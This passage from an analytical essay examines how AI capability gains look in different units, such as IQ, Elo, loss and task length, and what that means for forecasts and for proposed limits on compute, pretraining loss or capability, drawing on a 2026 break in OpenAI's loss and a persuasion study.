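| The AI's lead in IQ points | One person's chance | People needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
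| 50 | 1 in 82 | 57 |
| 100 | 1 in 6,600 | 4,500 |
| 200 | 1 in 43 million | 30 million |
| 300 | 1 in 280 billion | 200 billion |

The last figure is larger than the number of people who have ever lived. When a lead grows by the same number of points each year, the number of people needed to match it grows by a constant factor. At 50 points a year, that factor is 81.

The exact numbers depend on the shape of the curve far from the middle, where nobody has measured it. Some IQ questions have flatter curves, rising from 10% to 90% over 70 points, and for those about 370 people could make up for a 100-point lead. But these numbers assume that people try independently. People with similar training tend to get stuck in the same place, so more of them would be needed.

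People can also get around such thresholds by breaking a hard problem into easier ones. A theorem that nobody could prove directly may become manageable once others have proved four lemmas from different branches of mathematics. Science has produced results this way that no individual could have reached starting from nothing. But this takes time, and a smarter mind may see which four lemmas are needed.

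A related objection is that the best researchers seem to achieve far more than people only slightly less able. The LessWrong post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* uses Einstein as its example. In 1905, while working full time at the Swiss patent office, he proposed light quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity. Most physicists rejected light quanta for years, even after experiments had confirmed his predictions. Yet his brain was built like other people's, and he hadn't had three times as much training as a physics professor. If a small difference in ability had such a large effect on output, an AI that passes Einstein's level might suddenly achieve much more.

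Commenters on the post raised good objections. The first person to reach a discovery gets all the credit, even if others would have found it soon afterwards. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics of special relativity, so Einstein may have brought it forward by only a few years. A person slightly ahead of everyone else will always look far more productive, whatever the absolute level of ability. Someone as able as Einstein might achieve less today, because the easier discoveries have been made. Other commenters thought he was unusually creative rather than unusually intelligent, or that evolution had never tuned most brains for abstract physics. AI developers already tune their models for abstract reasoning, so a small adjustment to a model would be less likely to produce another Einstein.

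These objections weaken the case for a sudden jump in ability, but they are less reassuring about the effects of greater ability. If a researcher is so productive because they are slightly ahead of everyone else, an AI slightly ahead of every human researcher would have that advantage in all fields at once.

In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, but that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". Altman sells AI and needs investors to believe this, so his word isn't strong evidence. Ord makes the same point more cautiously, arguing that quality scales poorly with resources but financial returns might scale much better with quality, and that labs can justify huge costs if the result could do more than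 half of all human work.

At 1.2 SDs per OOM, value grows as fast as effective compute only if each SD multiplies value by 10^(1/1.2), or 6.8. The AI Futures Project's estimate for research taste is much lower, at 1.53 per SD. At that rate, ten times the compute gives only 1.7 times the value, so returns diminish sharply. But when effective compute grows by 1.4 OOMs a year, value still doubles every year. Practical advantage therefore grows exponentially, even though ability rises linearly. The argument for slow divergence holds only if value is proportional to ability, so it fails even with an estimate as modest as 1.53.

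Value would be super-exponential if each SD multiplied it by more than the previous SD did. Einstein might be an example of that within the human range, but there is no sign of this in the survey behind the AI Futures Project's figure.

### What ability can't buy

Defenders of slow divergence can reply that in many activities, something other than ability limits success. Luck is the simplest example. Suppose two firms compete for contracts, and 30% of the decisions are effectively coin flips. A firm that wins all the rest still loses half of the coin flips, so it wins 85% overall. More ability cannot raise that win rate, which is equivalent to an Elo lead of only 300 points.

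Chaos limits weather forecasting, and meteorologists usually put the furthest useful forecast of day-to-day weather at about two weeks. In chess the limit is perfect play, and in medicine it is often the speed of experiments. If finding a treatment normally takes four five-year trials in a row, three of which fail, a researcher with perfect judgement could run only the one that succeeds. That trial would still take five years, so even unlimited ability would speed up the work only fourfold.

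Difficulty can also rise as fast as ability does. At BP, ten times the computing power raised the share of successful wells by 43 percentage points, but the easy sites ran out, which lowered that share by 14 points a year. By those figures, BP had to double its computing power every year to keep its success rate constant, but its computing power grew by about 70% a year.

Practical results can also lag behind measured ability. Naam reports that from June to October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied.

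These are strong reasons to expect slow progress in particular activities, but weaker reasons to expect AI to pull away slowly overall. The limits differ between activities, and a capable AI, or whoever controls it, can focus on those where the limits are less restrictive. For example, nobody can forecast the weather a year ahead, but a company can win a market and an attacker can break into a network without such a forecast.

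### Chess, weather, mathematics and persuasion

Chess is the best example of AI pulling away slowly. Thompson and colleagues found that programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2019. At that pace, a 400-point lead takes more than a decade to build. Diminishing returns are only part of the reason. The other part is that the computing power used by chess programs grew by only 38% a year, or 0.14 OOMs. Effective compute for general AI has recently grown ten times as fast in OOMs. If compute for a game grew by 1.4 OOMs a year, with the same returns of 242 points per OOM, programs would gain about 340 points a year and go from level with the champion to nearly unbeatable in about two years.

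This is only an illustration, because 242 points is an average over a range in which the true rate fell steeply. But it shows that people who treat chess as a precedent for slow divergence are relying mostly on how slowly hardware used to improve.

Computers passed unaided people at weather forecasting almost from the start. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that doing the calculations of even the earliest numerical models by hand would have taken 204,800 people. Progress since then has been slow. NOAA's computing power grew by about 0.18 OOMs a year. At 16 hours of warning per OOM, that adds a day every eight years or so, close to the day per decade that meteorologists often quote. Faster growth in compute would use up the remaining week or so of possible improvement sooner, and then the gap would stop growing.

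Mathematics has almost none of these limits. Luck plays no part, a proof needs no experiment, and a computer can check it. Gains per OOM still look small on tests. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten times the inference compute added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath. But by late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. An average score is a poor guide to such results. If a model has one chance in a thousand of proving a theorem, the theorem adds almost nothing to its score, but a lab that can check proofs automatically can let the model try several hundred times and may find a proof. So while the score rises steadily, famous problems go abruptly from hopeless to solved, one after another.

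Persuasion has no proofs and plenty of noise, so one might expect skill to matter less. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. These are the average shifts towards the policy, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

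| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | 12.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points, more than the debaters' lead over random members of the public. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

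The lead came mostly from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap only to 4.1 points. When the researchers instead limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

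An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that larger models and better training made AI more persuasive insofar as they led it to put more information into its messages, and suggested that this could make it more persuasive than elite human persuaders. More compute therefore helped, but a forecaster who converted training compute into debating skill alone would have expected the AI to tie with the best debaters, as it did at human speed. In practice, the AI changed the minds of 48% of the people who had opposed a policy, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups. In a separate experiment with real money, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

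## How the choice of unit changes forecasts and limits

Suppose a lab gains 1,000 times more effective compute, or three OOMs, which takes a little over two years at the recent pace. How impressive the result sounds depends on the unit:

| Unit | Gain per OOM | Gain after three OOMs | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible prediction loss | 30% lower | 65% lower | the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues |
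| Epoch Capabilities Index | 9 points | 27 points | Meta's Llama models |
| Elo rating | 262 points (79 per doubling) | about 790 points, or 93 to one | search in the chess program Houdini 3 |
| Standard deviations | 1.2 | 3.6 | human exams and contests |
| IQ points | 50 | 150 | the pace of progress on benchmarks |
| Task length | 5 times as long | 125 times as long | METR's time horizons |
| Pace of research | 2.2 to 4 times as fast | 11 to 64 times as fast | a survey and Forethought's model |

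Total loss, including the irreducible part, falls by only 8%, so someone could describe the same forecast as an 8% improvement or a 125-fold one.

Even the two rows that compare AI with people give different results. If an AI starts level with the median member of a profession of two million, a gain of 3.6 SDs takes it to about 320th place. A gain of 150 IQ points, or 10 SDs, puts it twice as far above the median as the best person in the profession.

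### Which rates go beyond their data

The Elo rate comes from inference compute, not training compute. It is the gain from the last doubling tested with Houdini 3, so applying it to a factor of 1,000 means extrapolating over ten more doublings. The last doubling tested with Stockfish 8 added only 14 points. At that rate, ten doublings would add 140 points, giving a ratio of 2.2 to one instead of 93 to one.

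Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs relies heavily on the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were 1 to 1.5 OOMs apart, so three OOMs is at least twice the range of that evidence. The compute figures for the contest results, which also support the 1.2 SDs, include only reinforcement learning. The rate for the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from models far weaker than today's. Nobody has measured the pace of research with AI systems that differ in compute. The lower estimate of that pace depends on what lab staff think of their human colleagues, and the higher one depends on the parameters Forethought chose.

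A less obvious weakness of the rate for task length is that it depends on how fast effective compute is assumed to grow. METR found that task length is growing about tenfold a year, which works out to about fivefold per OOM if effective compute is growing by 1.4 OOMs a year. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in pace would imply 2.8 OOMs a year there. If that figure applied to METR's trend, each OOM would multiply task length by only 2.3, and three OOMs would multiply it by 12 instead of 125. The rate of 50 IQ points has the same problem, because it assumes that compute grows by one OOM a year.

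This error cancels out in a forecast for a particular date. A forecaster who uses 1.4 OOMs a year both to calculate the conversion rate and to predict next year gets METR's tenfold growth back, as they would with any other number. The error matters when compute growth speeds up or slows down, perhaps because chips run short or a law limits training runs, and those are the cases in which people most need a conversion rate.

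### Straight lines that bend

The choice of unit can also determine whether progress seems to be speeding up. The four models below came out about three and a half months apart. Their index scores come from Epoch AI, the task lengths come from Ho and colleagues' formula, and the last column is for a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 3 on which o3 gets 90%.

| Model | Index score | Task length | Benchmark score |
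|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | 1.9 hours | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 3.0 hours | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.1 | 4.9 hours | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 158.6 | 11.9 hours | 97.6% |

Between the first interval and the last, the gain in index points rises from 2.9 to 5.5, and the gain in task length rises from 1.1 hours to 7. The gain on the benchmark falls from 3.0 percentage points to 2.4. One person could report that AI is accelerating and another that it is slowing down, and both would be describing the same four models. (The index scores are uncertain by two points or so, which is enough to account for much of the apparent acceleration.)

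To see why this happens, let y be a score and f(y) the same score converted to another unit. The speed of progress in the new unit is

f′(y) × y′,

where y′ is the speed in the old unit and f′(y) is the steepness of the conversion. If y rises in a straight line, f(y) bends upwards wherever the conversion gets steeper and flattens wherever it levels off. As dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, points out, a linear rise in the capabilities index corresponds to an exponential rise in time horizon. If the index follows a series of straight lines, each steeper than the one before, task length grows faster than exponentially.

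Changing the unit can make steady progress look like gradual acceleration or slowdown, but it can't create or hide a sharp break. If y′ doubles from one month to the next, the speed in the new unit doubles too, because the steepness of the conversion hardly changes in a month. When two measures disagree about a sharp break, probably either they measure different things or at least one of them is noisy.

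Epoch AI found that the best index score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October. If the two measures were just different units for one underlying ability, the break would have come in the same month and, measured in doublings of task length, been the same size. Epoch AI found no break on the benchmark WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on WeirdML V2 and can't use outside tools, and labs have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at work under such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models, so it could have missed a break.

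### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss

The measures disagreed much more in 2026. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss, leaving out the company's unreleased model. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll reports that the ratio is between four and ten, depending on how METR fits the trend. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break at that time.

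If a model's index score depended only on its loss, the index would also have sped up about sevenfold. So the score must also depend on something else, and progress from that source must have slowed.

In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested, according to Techkoll, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. Both indices let models use many tokens, so they reward the skill. If they are right, OpenAI's progress came mostly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and more from pretraining in 2026. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports.

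Some made-up numbers illustrate what the explanation requires. The best index score rose by about 13 points a year from o3 to GPT-5.4 Pro. Suppose OpenAI's own scores rose at that pace both before and after the break in February 2026, and that each 0.1 fall in loss adds 5 points. Before the break, falling loss would have contributed about 1 point a year and everything else about 12. After it, falling loss would have contributed about 8 points a year and everything else about 5. For the explanation to hold, the other gains would have had to fall by more than half just as pretraining sped up.

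That would be an odd coincidence, but there are plausible reasons for it. OpenAI may have moved chips and researchers from reinforcement learning to pretraining. Returns to reinforcement learning may also have started to diminish, as Ord predicted.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a rival account of the loss itself, arguing that public information mostly explains the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it had a model known as Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. GPT-6.2 Astra's base model seems to have followed five or six months later, and outsiders usually estimate that a lab's largest training runs take three to four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used the chips it had accumulated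 for a few larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that others must improve on and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

Anthropic's loss curve gives gw's account some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR attributes this partly to Anthropic's loss having kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. On gw's account, a lab that had kept improving would have no backlog to catch up on, so its curve should have a smaller break.

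The break could also be partly measurement error. Ord has raised this possibility, and OpenAI admits that its held-out text is a small sample. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve.

The explanations from gw and METR are compatible, because gw's concerns why loss fell so quickly and METR's concerns why the indices didn't follow. The choice between a backlog and a lasting acceleration matters a lot for forecasts, though. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased model was at 0.732 in November 2026. Here is how long the rest would take:

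| Fall in loss per year | Time to 0.70 | Time to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156, the pace since February 2026 | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| 0.041, the average since GPT-4 | 9 months | 15 months |
| 0.022, the pace before February 2026 | 17 months | 28 months |

If most of the recent fall came from a backlog, the average since GPT-4 is probably the better guide, because it spreads the delayed gains over the years when researchers made them.

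### Whose trend the index follows

The industry's best index score is also the wrong measure to compare with one company's loss because, as nostalgebraist explains, it follows whichever lab is ahead. OpenAI took the lead after its models began improving faster in 2024, so for a while the industry trend was OpenAI's. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either lab sped up, and it took the lead after its pace doubled in late 2025. A change at OpenAI in 2026 might therefore have little effect on the industry's best score.

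Nostalgebraist attributes each lab's jump in index scores to large-scale reasoning training, which would also explain why OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat while its index score jumped in 2024. According to Raschka, loss and index scores can change by different amounts because loss measures only pretraining, which gives a model knowledge, while later training lets the model access that knowledge and the software around it lets the model apply it.

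Several different trends can fit one lab's scores on one index. METR drew a break in the trend of Anthropic's internal index, AECI, and dprkay redrew the chart with other lines. The data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. If the faster pace starts ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to use it, the factor is 1.69. A line through the smaller Opus models alone rises by 34.8 points a year, and one through the Mythos models by 27 to 29, so the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones unless one of the trends changed. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

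dprkay also suspects that capability indices are biased towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do. If so, the absence of a break in the index is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks.

### Limits on compute

Governments and labs that want to limit AI must choose a unit for the limit, and they face the same problems as forecasters. A big practical advantage of compute is that a lab can count the operations in a training run before it starts. But as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model.

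*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* converts three estimates of this improvement into halving times for the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and gets 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Halving every seven months would reduce that compute about 11-fold in two years. A law that set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations would then have to lower it to about 9 × 10²⁴ after two years to cover models of the same ability. With the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found, the threshold would have to fall to 3 × 10²⁴. The lower threshold would also cover many more developers, including some whose models are far from the frontier.

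A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on raw compute would miss.

### Limits on loss

Pachocki proposes loss as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. Developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitoring of a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

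A limit on loss covers better algorithms as well as more compute, provided the gains are in pretraining. Labs can also plan for it, because they can predict a large model's loss from small ones. But it's hard to know how much progress a limit allows without knowing the irreducible loss, E. On the earlier assumption that reducible loss shrinks by 30% per OOM, going from 0.732 to 0.70 takes 2.6 times the effective compute if E is 0.5, and 24 times if E is 0.65. If E is 0.70, no amount of compute is enough, so the limit never applies.

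Labs would also need a common way to measure loss. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token lower. A limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic earlier than OpenAI. OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this is easy, for example by dividing the total loss by the number of characters rather than tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a reasonable third party could easily put together a shared test set.

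They worry more that a company could game the limit by raising a model's loss in ways that are hard to spot. Auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. But companies may also have honest reasons to change the training objective, such as predicting several tokens at once, which would make it unclear whether a higher loss counted as cheating. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman calls loss very easy to game. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game, although a lab could trivially sabotage its loss on a particular dataset if it set out to.

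The most serious weakness of a limit on loss is that it leaves later training unrestricted. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks. One drawback, according to Lorica's summary of Kaplan's article, is that labs would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score of OpenAI's models rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. Ivanov estimates that open models' scores rise by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss. At 9 points per OOM, that is equivalent to a nearly sixfold increase in effective compute every year, even under a complete freeze on loss.

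Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build smarter AIs despite the limit.

Kaplan and Larsen et al. both also point out that labs could keep improving their training methods while a limit was in force. If algorithms became six times as efficient during a one-year freeze, a lab could jump by 0.78 OOMs as soon as the freeze ended, or about 0.9 SDs at Greenblatt's rate. If algorithms improved at the pace that Cotra's calculation implies for Anthropic, the jump would be 2.2 OOMs, or 2.6 SDs. Someone might also steal the unused methods, or a company might break the agreement and catch up with the old trend very quickly.

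Nearly every way of slowing AI down creates a similar backlog. Labs can return chips to capabilities research after moving them away, and they build up a stock of better models if they delay using new ones. Stein-Perlman still prefers compute caps or deployment delays to limits on finished models, because those limits leave the research untouched. Larsen and colleagues would adopt Pachocki's proposal anyway, since a backlog does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They would like the proposal much more if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

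That seems only partly right to me. A limit on research is much harder to verify than a limit on loss, since people can come up with ideas without a data centre.

### Limits on capability

A limit on what the finished model can do would cover pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning together. But the lab may not know it has crossed the limit until the model exists, and the test result depends on how the tester measures capability.

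On tasks where reasoning helps, a hundredfold larger token budget can add 13 to 21 index points, which is at least a year of progress at 13 points a year. A rule that doesn't fix the budget would let a lab pass the test by giving its model few tokens to reason with.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. The best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's version of the index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, while the top end of Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. A lab could therefore cross a limit on one version while staying below the same limit on the other.

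Scores can also change later, because the index is a statistical fit. Gemini 3 Pro has 154.0 points in one Epoch AI table and 153.1 in another. At 13 points a year, the difference equals almost four weeks of progress. That hardly matters for a chart, but a company whose model scored just above a legal limit would have reason to dispute the score.

Some rules limit the speed of progress instead of its level. Anthropic's restated threshold, for example, is a doubling of the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities. If a similar rule had applied to the whole industry since 2024, its effect would have depended on the measure. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, just short of the threshold. On METR's time horizons, it sped up by 40% that October, well short of the threshold. On OpenAI's pretraining loss, the threshold would not have been crossed until February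 2026, when the pace rose to seven times its old level.
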